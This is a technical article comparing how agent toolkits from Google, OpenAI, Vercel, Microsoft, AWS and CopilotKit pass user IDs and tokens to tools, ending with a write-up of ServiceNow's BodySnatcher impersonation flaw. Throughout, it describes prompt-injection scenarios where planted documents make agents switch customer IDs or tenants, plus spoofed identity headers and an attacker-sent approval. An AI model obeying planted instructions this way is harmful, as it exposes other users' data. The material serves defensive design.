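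This works well for a rule that applies to everyone, such as a list of permitted tables. It is less convenient for permissions that differ between users, because an application often creates its tools once and uses them for all its customers. The developer could create a separate tool for each role. Another option is to fix the tables in the tool, take the user ID from the session record and look up that user's permissions in the shop's database on every call. The lookup adds a database query, but a withdrawn permission stops working at the next call.

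### The agent's credentials and the user's

These checks all run inside the agent's program. If one fails to block a request that it should, the outside service may still refuse the request, depending on whose credentials the tool uses.

In what Google calls agent auth, the tool logs in with the agent's own account. If an administrator gives that account read-only access to a database, the tool can't write to it, regardless of the model's output. But as in the hotel service, the database can't identify which customer a request is for. Google considers this sufficient only if all users have the same access. It also advises developers to log which user prompted each action, since the outside service's records will show only the agent.

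With user auth, the tool uses a token that Ana provides through OAuth, a standard way to give an application limited access to an account. The outside service checks Ana's own permissions. If a planted letter made the agent request another customer's records, the service would reject the request, even if every check in the agent's program had failed.

The token may still allow more than the task requires. Administrators who add an ADK agent to Gemini Enterprise, Google's AI product for workplaces, choose the token's permissions when they set up the agent's access on the user's behalf. One example in Google Cloud's *Register and manage ADK agents hosted on Agent Runtime* grants read access to the user's Google Drive and Google Docs. An agent that needs one file could read many others.

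Where agents use their own accounts, it also matters which agent made a change. *Build zero-trust AI agents with Google's Agent Development Kit* (Saboo and Dong, 2026) assumes that an attacker can trick the model, so it puts the protections outside the model. In its demonstration, a refund agent signs each database entry with a key, and the database checks the signature before saving. The signature reveals whether someone altered the entry later, but it identifies the agent, not the customer. If an attacker tricked the agent into making a refund, the entry would still have a valid signature.

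Saboo and Dong therefore add a gateway that inspects database commands. In the demonstration, the order is worth $149, and the gateway blocks any order update that doesn't contain the text "149.00". This stops a $10,000 refund, but the gateway receives only the command's text, not the user's ID, so it would allow a $149 refund on another customer's order.

### User tokens in session state

User auth protects Ana only if her token stays safe, and ADK often keeps tokens in session state. In Gemini Enterprise, a tool can find the user's token there under a key such as `aaauth-google-identity`, according to Google Cloud's *Access credentials in ADK agents*. Its sample code reads the token and passes it to the tool as an injected argument, and the tool returns an error if there is no token.

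The model doesn't receive the token, but other tools in the session can read or replace it. The outside service would reject an invented token for customer 5120, but a tool could substitute an attacker's valid token, and the agent might then save Ana's files to the attacker's account. A leak seems more likely. For example, ADK's test server returns the whole session state on request, including any tokens. A stolen token works outside the agent until it expires or someone cancels it.

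Google's *Authenticating with tools* warns about storing tokens in session state, especially refresh tokens, which an application uses to get new access tokens when the old ones expire. For production, it recommends a secrets manager, which is a separate, protected store, or a service that manages credentials. Developers who keep credentials in session state should encrypt the storage and prevent untrusted clients from accessing it.

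The sample code in the same guide handles credentials less carefully. It converts the user's credentials to text with `creds.to_json()` and saves the result in session state. In Google's Python library, that text normally includes the refresh token and the client secret, which the application uses to identify itself to the login service. In the example that uses `user:my_api_credential`, a comment says the code saves the credential for later calls within the session, but the `user:` prefix makes it available in all of that user's sessions.

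Google's *Agent Identity Auth Manager for ADK* describes a managed alternative, which is in preview. The service stores users' tokens and lets developers review who has accessed them. The developer gives a tool the name of a login provider, and ADK gets the credentials from the service. The account that runs the agent needs permission to request them, so an attacker who could run code under that account might still get a user's token.

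## OpenAI, Vercel and Microsoft toolkits: data hidden from the model

ADK keeps session state out of the prompt by default, but any tool can change that state. Toolkits from OpenAI, Vercel and Microsoft also let developers store user data hidden from the model. How safe a user ID stored this way is depends on which code can change it and which tools receive it.

### One shared object in the OpenAI Agents SDK

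The OpenAI Agents SDK is a library for building agents in Python and TypeScript. The host application creates an object of any type and passes it to `Runner.run`, the function that starts a run. For Ana's shop, the code could look like this:

```python
@dataclass
class ShopUser:
    name: str
    user_id: str

@function_tool
async def find_orders(wrapper: RunContextWrapper[ShopUser],
                      limit: int) -> str:
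    """Find the customer's most recent orders."""
    return query_orders(wrapper.context.user_id, limit)

shop_agent = Agent[ShopUser](name="Shop", tools=[find_orders])

await Runner.run(shop_agent, input=question,
                 context=ShopUser(name="Ana", user_id="4817"))
```

The SDK passes the tool a `RunContextWrapper`, whose `context` field holds the `ShopUser` record. It works much like LangChain's `ToolRuntime`, so only `limit` is visible to the model. OpenAI's *Agent definitions* recommends this object for information about the authenticated user. Like LangGraph, the SDK doesn't check who the user is.

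The SDK doesn't send the object itself to the model, but the developer's code can still pass its contents to the model. In OpenAI's *Context management* for Python, the sample tool `fetch_user_age` returns a sentence that includes the user's name, which the model then reads.

A travel agent in OpenAI's *Context Engineering for Personalization* shows the model much more. Its context object holds a customer profile that includes the ID `crm_12345`, loyalty card numbers and a passport expiry date. When the agent starts, a hook (code that the SDK runs at a fixed point) turns the whole profile into text, and another function adds that text to the system prompt. OpenAI advises developers not to put every field from their internal systems in the profile, and points out that a tool can read a value from the object without showing it to the model.

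Seeing the customer ID doesn't let the model change it. But it could act on the wrong ID if a developer added a booking tool that let the model fill in `customer_id`. The example's system prompt tells the model that the user's latest message overrides everything else, which makes sense for a seat preference. If the user typed someone else's customer ID, a model following that rule would use the typed ID instead of the one in the profile.

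### Writing to the shared object

OpenAI describes the context as an object that code can "read from, write to and call methods on". The travel agent's `save_memory_note` tool writes text from the model to the same object that holds the profile. The tool only adds to a list of notes, so it can't alter the customer ID.

The notes have little protection. The tool's description tells the model not to save instructions or sensitive data, but the code only trims spaces and tidies the keywords. After the session, a second model merges the notes into long-term memory, which is included in the next session's system prompt. Both models would have to fail to filter out a planted instruction for it to get there, but no ordinary code would check it. OpenAI says the prompt's rules for using memory are not a security boundary.

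In OpenAI's airline example, which the software vendor Maxim AI reproduces, a tool for changing seats takes a booking's confirmation number from the model and saves it in the context. Any later tool that reads the confirmation number from the context gets the number the model supplied. The seat tool checks that the context contains a flight number, but not that the booking belongs to this passenger. It saves the confirmation number before that check, so the number stays in the context even if the check fails.

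As in LangChain, a developer can prevent such assignments with a frozen dataclass, but the travel agent's customer ID would first need its own field.

### When one agent hands over to another

A shop might have one agent that greets customers and another that handles refunds. In the OpenAI SDK, the first agent's model can transfer the conversation by calling a tool such as `transfer_to_refund_agent`. OpenAI calls this a handoff. The refund agent's tools then read the same context object, so they get Ana's user ID without the model passing it on.

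The refund agent also receives any earlier changes to the object. Suppose the greeting agent has a tool called `switch_account`, for customers with two accounts, which saves an account number supplied by the model as the new `user_id`. If a planted letter makes the model switch to customer 5120, the refund agent will work on that customer's orders. As in the LangChain attack, the tools that read the ID would give no sign of the change.

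By default, the refund agent also reads the entire conversation, including any planted text. OpenAI's *Handoffs* for Python describes input filters, which edit the conversation before the next agent reads it. One ready-made filter removes all tool calls. It would probably remove a letter that the greeting agent had opened with a tool, but not that agent's summary of the letter. It would also leave the changed user ID in place.

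The model can attach a few values to a handoff, such as a reason and a priority. OpenAI's *Handoffs* for TypeScript tells developers to use these for details that the model decides, and to keep the application's own data in the run context. But a callback that runs at the handoff receives both, and in one of the TypeScript examples both have the type `EscalationData`, so a type checker couldn't warn a developer who mixed them up.

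A developer can also offer one agent to another as a tool, so the first agent stays in charge. According to OpenAI's *Context Management* for TypeScript, the two agents share one context by default. They also share the record of which tool calls have approval. Every agent and tool in a run must use the same type of context, so a developer can't give the refund agent a smaller object with only the data it needs.

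OpenAI warns TypeScript developers to keep secrets out of the context if they save a run, for instance while it waits for a person's approval. The saved run apparently includes the context, unlike LangGraph's checkpoints. An application that resumes such a run should therefore look up the user's permissions again.

### Vercel's separate context for each tool

Vercel, a web-hosting company, maintains the AI SDK, a TypeScript library for building agents. Vercel's *Runtime and Tool Context* divides the data between a runtime context for the whole run and a tool context for each tool. A tool receives only its own. Ana's user ID would go in the tool context of `findOrders`:

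```ts
const findOrders = tool({
  description: "Find the customer's most recent orders",
  inputSchema: z.object({ limit: z.number() }),
  contextSchema: z.object({ userId: z.string() }),
  execute: async ({ limit }, { context }) =>
    queryOrders(context.userId, limit),
});

await generateText({
  model, prompt: question, tools: { findOrders },
  toolsContext: { findOrders: { userId: '4817' } },
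});
```

`inputSchema` describes what the model supplies, and `contextSchema` describes what the application supplies. The SDK checks the tool context against its schema before passing it to the tool. This catches a missing user ID or one of the wrong type, but not a valid ID for the wrong user, such as customer 5120's in place of Ana's.

Developers have to put the user ID where the code that checks permissions can read it. In one of Vercel's examples, the runtime context contains `user_123`, while the tool `customerLookup` receives an API key and a region. The model supplies the ID of the customer to look up. The tool can't compare the two IDs because the SDK doesn't pass it the runtime context. This is fine if the users are support staff who may look up any customer. In Ana's shop, the developer would need to add her ID to the tool context or check the call in an approval callback, which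 can read the runtime context before the tool runs.

The same example sets `user_123` when it creates the agent. If a web server created one such agent at startup and used it for all customers, every run would have that ID. For data that changes between runs, Vercel directs developers to `prepareCall`, a function that can set the context for each run.

Vercel tells developers to treat tool context as immutable inside tools, but doesn't describe a mechanism that enforces this. Changes should go through `prepareStep`, a function that runs before each model call and can return new values for the runtime context and the tool contexts. Reviewers can then look in one place for changes to the user ID.

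Developers can still introduce errors through `prepareStep`. It can read the previous step, so a developer might copy an account number from the model's output into a tool context. A developer might also update the user ID in the runtime context but not in a tool context. The application's callbacks would then record one customer while the tool opened another's account.

Vercel also says that an untrusted or third-party tool can't read another tool's credentials. This is true of the data that the SDK passes to each tool. But tools normally run in the same process as the rest of the application, and Vercel's examples load API keys from environment variables, which any code in that process can read, including a malicious tool. The separation protects better against careless code, such as a weather tool that writes everything it receives to an error log.

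A hidden value can also reach the model through a tool's description. The SDK lets developers write a function that builds the description from the tool context, and the SDK sends the result to the model. If the function included Ana's user ID, the model would receive it.

### Keeping context out of telemetry

Many applications send telemetry, a record of what happened in each run, to an outside monitoring service. A user ID or an access token could end up there even if the model never saw it. The AI SDK leaves each context field out of telemetry unless the developer chooses to include it. In the `customerLookup` example, the monitoring service gets the request ID and the region, but not the user ID, the tenant ID or the API key.

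The developer can mark only top-level fields. If an application kept Ana's name and access token in a `user` field, marking `user` would send both. The filters also apply only to context, so they wouldn't remove a user ID from a prompt. Callbacks and returned results still contain the full context, and an application that writes them to its own log will record the API key. Vercel therefore advises against treating the filters as a general security boundary.

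### Microsoft's argument-filling middleware

Microsoft's Agent Framework is a toolkit for C# and Python. In the C# examples in Microsoft's *Runtime Context*, the model writes a tool call, and middleware then adds values to the call's arguments. The tool, `SendEmail`, takes a recipient's address, the sender's user ID and a tenant, which is the customer organization the sender belongs to. If the call has no tenant, the tool uses `default`.

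All three are ordinary C# parameters. According to Microsoft's *AIFunctionFactory.Create Method*, the reference page for the method that turns C# code into a tool, ordinary parameters appear in the tool schema by default. The model therefore sees the user ID and tenant fields and can fill them in.

Microsoft shows two ways for middleware to set the tenant. In simplified form, the code is:

```csharp
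// Add a tenant only if the call has none
if (!context.Arguments.ContainsKey("tenant"))
    context.Arguments["tenant"] = "contoso";

// Overwrite the tenant with the host application's value
if (props.TryGetValue("tenant", out var tenant))
    context.Arguments["tenant"] = tenant;
```

`context.Arguments` starts with the values that the model wrote, and `props` holds the values that the host application passed in at the start of the run. Suppose a Contoso employee asks the agent to email a summary of a document, and a line planted in the document leads the model to set the tenant to `fabrikam`, another customer of the same service. The code that adds a tenant only if it is absent leaves `fabrikam` in place. The overwriting code replaces it with `contoso`, as long as the host application passed that value in.

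| Tenant from the model | Tenant from the host application | Result if the middleware adds only when absent | Result if the middleware overwrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | `contoso` | `contoso` | `contoso` |
| `fabrikam` | `contoso` | `fabrikam` | `contoso` |
| None | None | `contoso` | `default` |
| `fabrikam` | None | `fabrikam` | `fabrikam` |

The last row shows a weakness in the overwriting example. If the host application doesn't pass a tenant, the middleware skips the replacement and calls the tool anyway. The same happens with the user ID. Because that argument is required, the tool will normally run with a value the model wrote, perhaps an ID from the document. A safer version would reject the call when the host application's value is missing.

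The overwriting middleware doesn't hide the values from the model either. `SendEmail` includes the user ID and tenant in its confirmation message, so both are in the model's context after the first call.

### The same default in Python

Microsoft's Python example also adds a tenant only if there isn't one, using `setdefault`. But the tool would not use a tenant from the model, because it reads the tenant from `kwargs`, a dictionary that keeps the host application's values separate from the model's `arguments`. The tool schema also has no tenant field.

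The default can still hide a mistake by the host application. If the application didn't pass the tenant for an employee of Fabrikam, the email would go out for Contoso. The user ID has no default, so the tool stops with an error if the ID is missing.

When one Python agent uses another as a tool, the second agent's tools also receive the values in `kwargs`. They can't access the first agent's session, which holds its conversation history and state, unless the developer sets `propagate_session=True`. These tools can therefore identify the user without being able to change the first agent's state. An OpenAI agent used this way would share the whole context object.

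C# developers can get a similar separation by removing the user ID and tenant from the tool's parameters. The tool can then read the host application's values directly from the current run. Microsoft describes arguments from the model as "unvalidated and untrusted" and suggests making the tool a method of an object that holds the trusted data. The library can create a new object for each call.

Microsoft's *Access data in functions* also describes building the data into the tool when the application creates it, as Google's guide does with the query policy. To include a user ID this way, the application would have to create a new tool for each user.

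### Hiding a value and protecting it

The model can control a value that is hidden from it. In the airline example, a later tool could read the confirmation number from the context without showing it in a tool schema, but the model would have chosen the number. By contrast, the model can read the travel agent's customer ID in the system prompt but can't change the copy in the profile, because the example has no tool that writes there.

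Used as documented, the designs provide these properties:

| Design | Hidden from the model | Protected from change | Limited to certain tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's shared context | Yes, unless code copies it into a prompt or a tool result | No, unless the developer freezes the object | No, every tool, hook and agent shares it |
| Vercel's tool context | Yes, unless code copies it into a prompt, a tool result or a tool description | By convention inside tools; `prepareStep` can replace it | Yes, each tool receives only its own |
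| Microsoft's C# middleware, adding only if absent | No, the model sees the argument and can set it | No, the model's value survives | No, the middleware adds it to every call it handles |
| Microsoft's C# middleware, overwriting | No, the model sees the argument, though not at first the host application's value | From the model only, if the host application passes a value | No, the middleware adds it to every call it handles |
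| Microsoft's Python `kwargs` | Yes, unless code copies it into a prompt or a tool result | From the model's arguments; middleware can change it | No, all tools can read it, including those of an agent used as a tool |

API keys and access tokens mainly need to be kept secret and shared as little as possible, because anyone who obtains one can use it outside the agent. A user ID mainly needs protection from change. An attacker who knows Ana's user ID gains nothing from the agent if its tools accept the ID only from a place the model can't write to.

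## Amazon Bedrock AgentCore: who verifies the user at startup

The toolkits described so far accept whatever user ID the host application gives them. If the application starts Alice's run with Bob's ID, freezing the context only keeps Bob's ID in place until the run ends. Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a set of services from Amazon Web Services (AWS) for hosting agents, can check who the user is before any agent code runs, depending on how the developer sets up the agent.

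AWS's *Authenticate and authorize with Inbound Auth and Outbound Auth* describes two ways to identify a hosted agent's user. In one, the caller signs the request with its own AWS credentials and adds a header containing a user ID. In the other, the caller sends a signed token that the user received at login. Each deployed agent accepts only one of these methods, so a company that needs both has to deploy two versions.

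### From the request to the user's Google account

Suppose a company has an agent that lists files in its employees' Google Drives. The agent needs an access token for each employee's Google account. AgentCore gets the token when the employee first consents and stores it in a token vault under the agent's identity and the employee's user ID.

With the header, a request from Alice goes through these steps:

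1. Alice's browser sends her question to the company's web server.
2. The web server signs a request to AgentCore with its AWS credentials and puts `alice` in the header `X-Amzn-Bedrock-AgentCore-Runtime-User-Id`.
3. IAM, the AWS permission system, checks that the web server may call this agent.
4. AgentCore exchanges the user ID for a workload access token, a record signed by AWS that names both the agent and the user.
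5. When a tool needs Google Drive, the AWS library presents the workload access token to the vault and receives Alice's Google token.

The exchange in step 4 needs only the agent's name and a user ID, according to AWS's *get_workload_access_token_for_user_id*. AWS's *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime* calls this ID an "opaque string", meaning AgentCore doesn't check it against any login. The signature from step 2 can't confirm that the user is Alice, because it identifies only the web server.

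The developer's code doesn't have to handle the header, according to an answer in the AWS forum thread *Regarding X-Amzn-Bedrock-AgentCore-Runtime-User-Id*. Someone reviewing that code would see a tool requesting a Google token, but not where the user ID came from.

To use a login token, Alice first logs in through an identity provider, a login service such as Amazon Cognito. The provider gives her a signed token in the common JSON Web Token (JWT) format, which her browser includes in the request. AgentCore checks the token's issuer, signature and expiry date. If any check fails, the agent's code never runs. Otherwise, AgentCore exchanges the JWT for a workload access token through AWS's *get_workload_access_token_for_jwt* call, which takes the JWT instead of a user ID. The vault then works as in step 5.

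The developer can also require tokens to be for specific applications and audiences, and AWS recommends setting every available check. Without these checks, the agent might accept a token that the same identity provider issued to Alice for another application.

If the agent needs other details from the JWT, such as a role, the developer can have AgentCore pass the JWT to the agent. The AWS sample code for reading the JWT doesn't check its signature, because AgentCore has already done so. If a developer moved this code to a server that didn't check signatures, the agent would accept any token, including one that Alice had written herself.

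### Alice sends Bob's ID

Suppose the company uses the header, and its web server copies the user ID from a field that the browser sends. Alice uses her browser's developer tools to change `alice` to `bob`. The web server signs the request as usual, IAM allows it, and AgentCore issues a valid workload access token for Bob. The vault returns Bob's Google token, and the agent shows Alice a list of Bob's files.

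Bob doesn't need to be online, as long as he has used the agent before. AWS's *Obtain OAuth 2.0 access token* explains that AgentCore also stores refresh tokens, which last about 30 days by default, so it doesn't have to ask the user for consent again. It would ask again if the developer had set `force_authentication` to true.

The vault doesn't prevent this. It validates every request independently to protect users from misbehaving agent code, according to AWS's *Provide identity and credential management for agent applications*. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP02 Separate agent and human user permission* adds that an agent can't retrieve tokens obtained for a different user. Both protections rely on the user ID in the workload access token, which in this case is Bob's. (An agent also acted as the wrong user in the ServiceNow flaw CVE-2025-12420.)

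AWS recommends four controls for the header. Their effect depends on whether Alice goes through the web server or calls AgentCore directly with her own AWS credentials.

| Control | Alice calls AgentCore directly | Alice goes through the web server |
|---|---|---|
| Give only the web server permission to send the header | Stops her | Doesn't stop her, because the server has permission |
| Have the web server take the user ID from her login | No effect | Stops her |
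| Log who sent which user ID | Records the call under her name | Records the call under the server's name |
| Deny the header for this agent | Stops her | Stops her, along with every legitimate use of the header |

The first control works because a request with the header needs a separate permission, `InvokeAgentRuntimeForUser`, in addition to the ordinary permission to call the agent. The web server needs both, so if Alice goes through it, the server has to take her ID from her login session and ignore the one from the browser.

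Audit logs help only after the fact. AWS advises companies to record which AWS identity supplied each user ID, but if all employees use the same web server, every entry shows that server's identity. To identify Alice, an investigator would also need the server's record of who was logged in.

If an agent doesn't need the header, the company can deny it with an IAM rule that overrides any permission granted elsewhere. For agents that always receive a JWT, AWS recommends also denying the call that exchanges a user ID for a workload access token. Any code running in an agent's environment can get the agent's own AWS credentials, and for agents created before 13 October 2025, the documented policy for those credentials allows this call. An attacker who can run code in such an agent's environment could probably request a token for Bob, even if the agent accepts only JWTs from outside.

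AWS considers the header acceptable for early testing, before the application has an identity provider. An organization that manages its own user IDs may also use it if another system has already established who the user is. For production use with an identity provider, AWS recommends the JWT. The exception for organizations is reasonable if their server always sends the correct user ID, but AgentCore won't detect a wrong one.

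### Sessions and consent links

A valid JWT doesn't show that the conversation belongs to the user who sent the token. AgentCore runs each session in its own small virtual machine, but AWS says it doesn't enforce which user may use which session. If Alice sent her own JWT with Bob's session ID, the company's server would have to refuse the request. Otherwise she might be able to continue Bob's conversation or read files the agent had left in the virtual machine.

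The consent step has a similar problem. To get access to a Google account, AgentCore creates a consent page link that is valid for 10 minutes. If Alice starts a request but sends the link to Bob, and he consents, AgentCore could store the token for Bob's Google account under Alice's ID. Her agent could then read his files.

AWS's *OAuth 2.0 authorization URL session binding* describes the safeguard. After consent, AgentCore sends the browser back to a page on the company's website. That page compares the user who started the request with the user who is now logged in. If they match, the page has AgentCore fetch and store the token. Otherwise, it does nothing, and AgentCore never gets Bob's token. An AWS toolkit handles this step during local development, but a company that deploys the agent has to build the page itself.

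### Leaving the decision to the database

Even with a verified JWT, an agent can open the wrong records if its tools take the user ID from agent state and something has changed that ID. To prevent this, *Propagate user authorization context in AI agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, an August 2026 post on the AWS Security Blog, moves the access decision to the services that hold the data. In its example, Sales and Finance employees use the same agent, but each department should see only its own records.

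Suppose Alice works in Sales. When she logs in, Cognito runs a function that adds her department to her tokens. Her browser sends an access token and an ID token to AgentCore, which checks the access token and passes the ID token to the agent. When the agent needs data from DynamoDB, an AWS database, it sends the ID token to the AWS Security Token Service. This service checks the token's signature, expiry, issuer and audience, then returns temporary credentials tagged "Sales". The agent queries the database with these credentials, and IAM allows only queries for Sales records.

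Suppose a planted document leads the agent to change the department in its state from Sales to Finance, and the agent then requests Finance invoices from the database. IAM denies the request because the credentials still have the Sales tag, which came from Alice's signed token and not from agent state. The agent's own AWS role has no access to the database, so the agent can't use it to avoid the check. If a developer later gave that role read access, for instance to make testing easier, the check would no longer protect the data.

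The tag in this example identifies a department, so an attacker who controlled the agent during Alice's run could still read every Sales record. A shop like Ana's would need a customer ID instead. The sample code also doesn't check that the access token and the ID token belong to the same person. If Alice stole Bob's ID token, she could send it with her own access token and read Finance records.

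AgentCore exchanges Alice's identity for a token that is valid only for her account in Salesforce, a service companies use to keep track of customers. The sample query for recent sales opportunities doesn't specify a department, and Salesforce determines which ones Alice may see.

Amazon Bedrock Knowledge Bases, an AWS service for searching documents, doesn't allow the same kind of check, because IAM rules can't evaluate the filter in a search request. The agent's code has to read the department from Alice's token and add it to the filter. If an attacker could change that value before the search, the agent would get Finance documents.

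AWS acknowledges this weakness and suggests that companies needing stricter isolation create a separate knowledge base for each department. But this helps only if the agent searches with credentials limited to the user's department, as it does when it queries the database. If the agent's own role could open every knowledge base, the agent's code would still decide which one to search.

### What the downstream checks cost to build

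For the database, the company has to write the function that adds departments to tokens, register Cognito with IAM, create a role with the right policies and configure AgentCore to pass on the ID token. It also has to organize the table by department, because the IAM rule checks the key DynamoDB uses to group records. An existing table organized by customer number would need a new layout or a different rule.

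At least one likely mistake does not expose the wrong records to anyone. If the company forgets to allow tags on the temporary credentials, the Security Token Service drops the tag without an error, and IAM then denies access to the data. Developers may take a while to find the cause.

For Salesforce, an administrator has to register Cognito as a login provider, add code that matches incoming tokens to Salesforce users, enter each user's Cognito ID and set up record-sharing rules. If a service doesn't support this kind of token exchange, the agent could ask the user for consent through a browser, which doesn't work for background tasks. It could also use a service account with broad access, but the agent's code would have to filter the results.

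Permission changes also take time to reach the database. Cognito tokens last an hour by default, and the temporary database credentials last 15 minutes. If Alice moved from Sales to Finance just after logging in, the agent could keep reading Sales records on her behalf for up to about 75 minutes.

### CopilotKit: what the browser can change

In the AWS example, the browser sends only a question and two signed tokens. CopilotKit, a toolkit for adding agents to web pages, lets the page send several other kinds of data, most of which the user can edit.

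The web page sends the user's login token in the `Authorization` header. CopilotKit's *Authentication* tells developers to verify the token on the server in the `onRequest` function, which runs before any agent code. Developers must supply the check themselves, because `verifyJwt` in the example is only a placeholder.

A second server function, `identifyUser`, returns the user's ID, which CopilotKit uses to decide which conversations the caller may open. CopilotKit accepts this ID without checking it. If the developer's code reads the ID from an ordinary header or the request body, it "hands every caller the ability to name themselves". Some kinds of request never trigger `identifyUser`, so it can't replace `onRequest`.

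Unless the developer uses `identifyUser` or writes their own check, anyone with a conversation's ID can read and continue that conversation. Like assistant-ui, CopilotKit doesn't treat the ID as authorization, even if it is random and hard to guess.

In CopilotKit's *Shared State*, the page can also write a user's preferences to agent state with `agent.setState`, and the agent reads them on its next run. This is useful for settings such as the language of the answers. But a user can change what the browser sends, so a flag such as LangChain's `authenticated` is no safer here than in a direct request to LangChain's server.

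CopilotKit offers `useAgentContext` for data the agent should only read, such as the user's name or time zone. The agent can't change these values, but the user can change them. CopilotKit's *Agent Read-Only Context* describes each value as "a claim your frontend made" and tells developers to get facts that grant access, such as the authenticated user, from the server.

The page can send more data as run properties. AG-UI, the protocol that CopilotKit uses to connect pages to agents, passes these to the agent "untouched". According to CopilotKit's *Configurable*, some LangGraph adapters copy values from these properties into the run's configuration. LangGraph's own server puts the verified user in the same configuration, so a `tenant_id` that a tool finds there may have come from the page instead of the server. In CopilotKit's example, the server creates an agent for each request with the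 tenant ID already set, so it doesn't rely on the browser for the ID.

| What the browser sends | Can the user change it? | Does the server verify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Login token | Not without invalidating the signature | Yes, if the developer's `onRequest` function checks it |
| Conversation ID | Yes | Only if `identifyUser` or the developer's own code checks who owns the conversation |
| Agent state from `setState` | Yes | No, unless the developer adds a check |
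| Context from `useAgentContext` | Yes | No |
| Run properties | Yes | No |

Putting a login token in run properties doesn't log the user in, because CopilotKit doesn't turn those properties into an `Authorization` header. If the server has its own token for connecting to the agent, the server's header overrides any header of the same name sent by the page, so a user can't replace that token from the browser (CopilotKit).

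### Messages that the client made up

The conversation history can come from the browser too. Microsoft warns that a client with direct access to an AG-UI server can insert messages that look like the developer's instructions or the model's tool calls. It recommends putting a trusted server between the browser and the agent. That server should accept only the user's text and simple preferences, and create the rest of the request itself.

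AgentCore had a flaw of this kind in its harness, a ready-made program that runs a model and its tools. AWS's *CVE-2026-18830* (2026) reports that a caller could put a tool call in the last message of a request, and the harness could run it without involving the model. The caller had to be authenticated and could reach only the tools set up for that harness. Since 31 July 2026, AWS has rejected such messages before they reach the agent.

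An agent that relied on the model to refuse unsuitable requests would have had no protection from this flaw, but a tool that checked the authenticated user's permissions in its own code could still have refused the call.

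## The ServiceNow flaw CVE-2025-12420: an agent acting as the wrong user

ServiceNow sells cloud software that companies use for IT support and other internal services. Until October 2025, a flaw in its AI products let an outsider send requests in the name of an employee. If the employee was an administrator, an AI agent would carry out the requests with an administrator's permissions. Aaron Costello of the security firm AppOmni discovered the flaw and called it BodySnatcher. As with AgentCore's user ID header, the software acted on an unverified name, but this attacker didn't need an account.

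### How a message reached an account

ServiceNow's chatbot, Virtual Agent, runs fixed workflows called topics for tasks such as resetting a password or filing a support ticket. Employees can also use it from Slack or Microsoft Teams without logging in to ServiceNow. The Virtual Agent API receives the messages sent from these outside apps.

Suppose Alice asks for a new laptop in Slack. The company's Slack integration sends ServiceNow a secret, which works as a password, to show that the message comes from the integration. ServiceNow also has to find Alice's account. A feature called auto-linking can match the Slack user to a ServiceNow user, and the rest of the conversation then runs under that user's account.

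ServiceNow later added integrations for AI agents through an application called Now Assist AI Agents. AppOmni found two mistakes in how ServiceNow had set them up. Every customer's system had the same secret, so anyone who learned it could send messages to any customer with these integrations active. Auto-linking also required only an email address, without multi-factor authentication (further proof of identity, such as a code from the user's phone).

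ServiceNow therefore had no proof that the sender owned the account. The secret could identify only an integration, and an email address is usually easy to find. Even if a company required its administrators to log in to the ServiceNow website with a password and a phone code, these messages bypassed that login.

AppOmni describes the attack as needing only an email address, though the attacker also needed the shared secret. The request therefore passed an authentication check, but only for the integration. ServiceNow then trusted whatever user the integration named.

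### From a chatbot to an agent

AppOmni judged that these mistakes on their own posed a "relatively minimal" risk. An attacker could have the chatbot pass a message to a human support worker, who would see a request that seemed to come from an administrator and might fall for it, as with any phishing message. But ServiceNow sent the replies to a preset address that the attacker didn't control, so the attacker couldn't hold a conversation. The risk was probably higher at companies whose own topics could make sensitive changes.

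ServiceNow's agents let an attacker do far more with the impersonation. Outside agents can send work to ServiceNow's agents through a separate interface that requires a login. Costello found that this interface converts each request into the format of the Virtual Agent API and puts it in the same queue. An attacker could therefore skip the login by sending a suitable message to the Virtual Agent API, which would start an agent through an internal topic.

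An agent could run outside testing even in a channel where the company had not enabled Now Assist, as long as the agent was active and the calling user had the necessary permissions. According to AppOmni, people had generally believed this was impossible. ServiceNow treated the user selected by auto-linking as the calling user. If the attacker had given an administrator's email address, the permission check succeeded and the agent ran under the administrator's account.

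### What Costello demonstrated and what he inferred

Costello used the Record management AI agent, an example agent that ServiceNow supplied with its Now Assist application. One of the agent's tools could create a record in any table, including the tables for user accounts and roles. Without logging in, he had the agent create a new user and make that user an administrator. He then reset the new user's password through the ordinary "Forgot Password?" process and logged in with full access to the platform.

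ServiceNow had set the tool to ask for confirmation before it acted, and the agent asked twice. The attacker couldn't see either question, because both went to the same fixed address as the other replies. The attacker could still send an approval, and ServiceNow accepted it as the administrator's. The real administrator didn't have to approve anything, so this differs from the problem that worries Surapani and colleagues, which is people approving requests mechanically.

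Costello couldn't read all of ServiceNow's code, so AppOmni gives a "best effort" account of the hidden parts based on the surrounding code. One hidden part chooses the workflow that divides an agent's goal into smaller tasks. These gaps leave some doubt about how ServiceNow passes a request to an agent, but Costello confirmed the result by logging in to the new account and seeing that it had the administrator role.

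AppOmni also describes attacks it didn't demonstrate. It says an attacker could have reached Social Security numbers, health information and financial records. It argues that requiring employees to log in through the company's central login service wouldn't have helped, because the attacker could have told the agent to allow direct logins. Both claims are plausible for an attacker with administrator access. AppOmni calls BodySnatcher the most severe AI-driven vulnerability found so far, but it sells a product that protects ServiceNow agents and doesn't compare the flaw with others in any detail.

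MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), the official entry in the public catalogue of security flaws, is more restrained. It states that someone without a login could impersonate a user and "perform the operations that the impersonated user is entitled to perform."

### What the agent added to the impersonation

Any impersonation flaw gives an attacker some use of the victim's permissions. The chat channel had limited that use because a topic can only follow the steps its developer wrote. The agent, however, accepted a goal in ordinary language and worked out the steps itself. Its tool could write to any table, so the attacker could ask it to create almost any record that an administrator could.

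To make the new user an administrator, the attacker needed the ID that ServiceNow had given that user, but ServiceNow would have sent it to the fixed address, where the attacker couldn't see it. Costello asked the agent to create the user and make it an administrator in one request, so the agent already had the ID when it reached the second step.

An attacker wouldn't have had to study each company's agents either, because ServiceNow supplied the same agent to many customers. Costello told TechInformed that all customers were at risk for this reason. His own write-up supports a narrower claim, because the agent came only with the Now Assist application.

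The agent was dangerous mainly because it could create any record on request. A conventional program with that ability would have been nearly as dangerous, and an agent that could only look up the status of a laptop order would have added little to the original flaw. Costello similarly told TechInformed that the more agents a company has built for powerful or sensitive actions, the more an attacker can do.

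According to MITRE, ServiceNow filed the flaw under "Execution with Unnecessary Privileges", not under a category for missing authentication. The demonstrated attack depended on both impersonation and the agent's power. The outsider had to impersonate a user to use the agent, and would have achieved much less if the agent had been less powerful.

### Why the model did not need to be deceived

ServiceNow had identified the user as an administrator, and administrators create accounts and assign roles as part of their job, so the model had no reason to refuse Costello's request. A model that refused such requests would also have refused them from real administrators.

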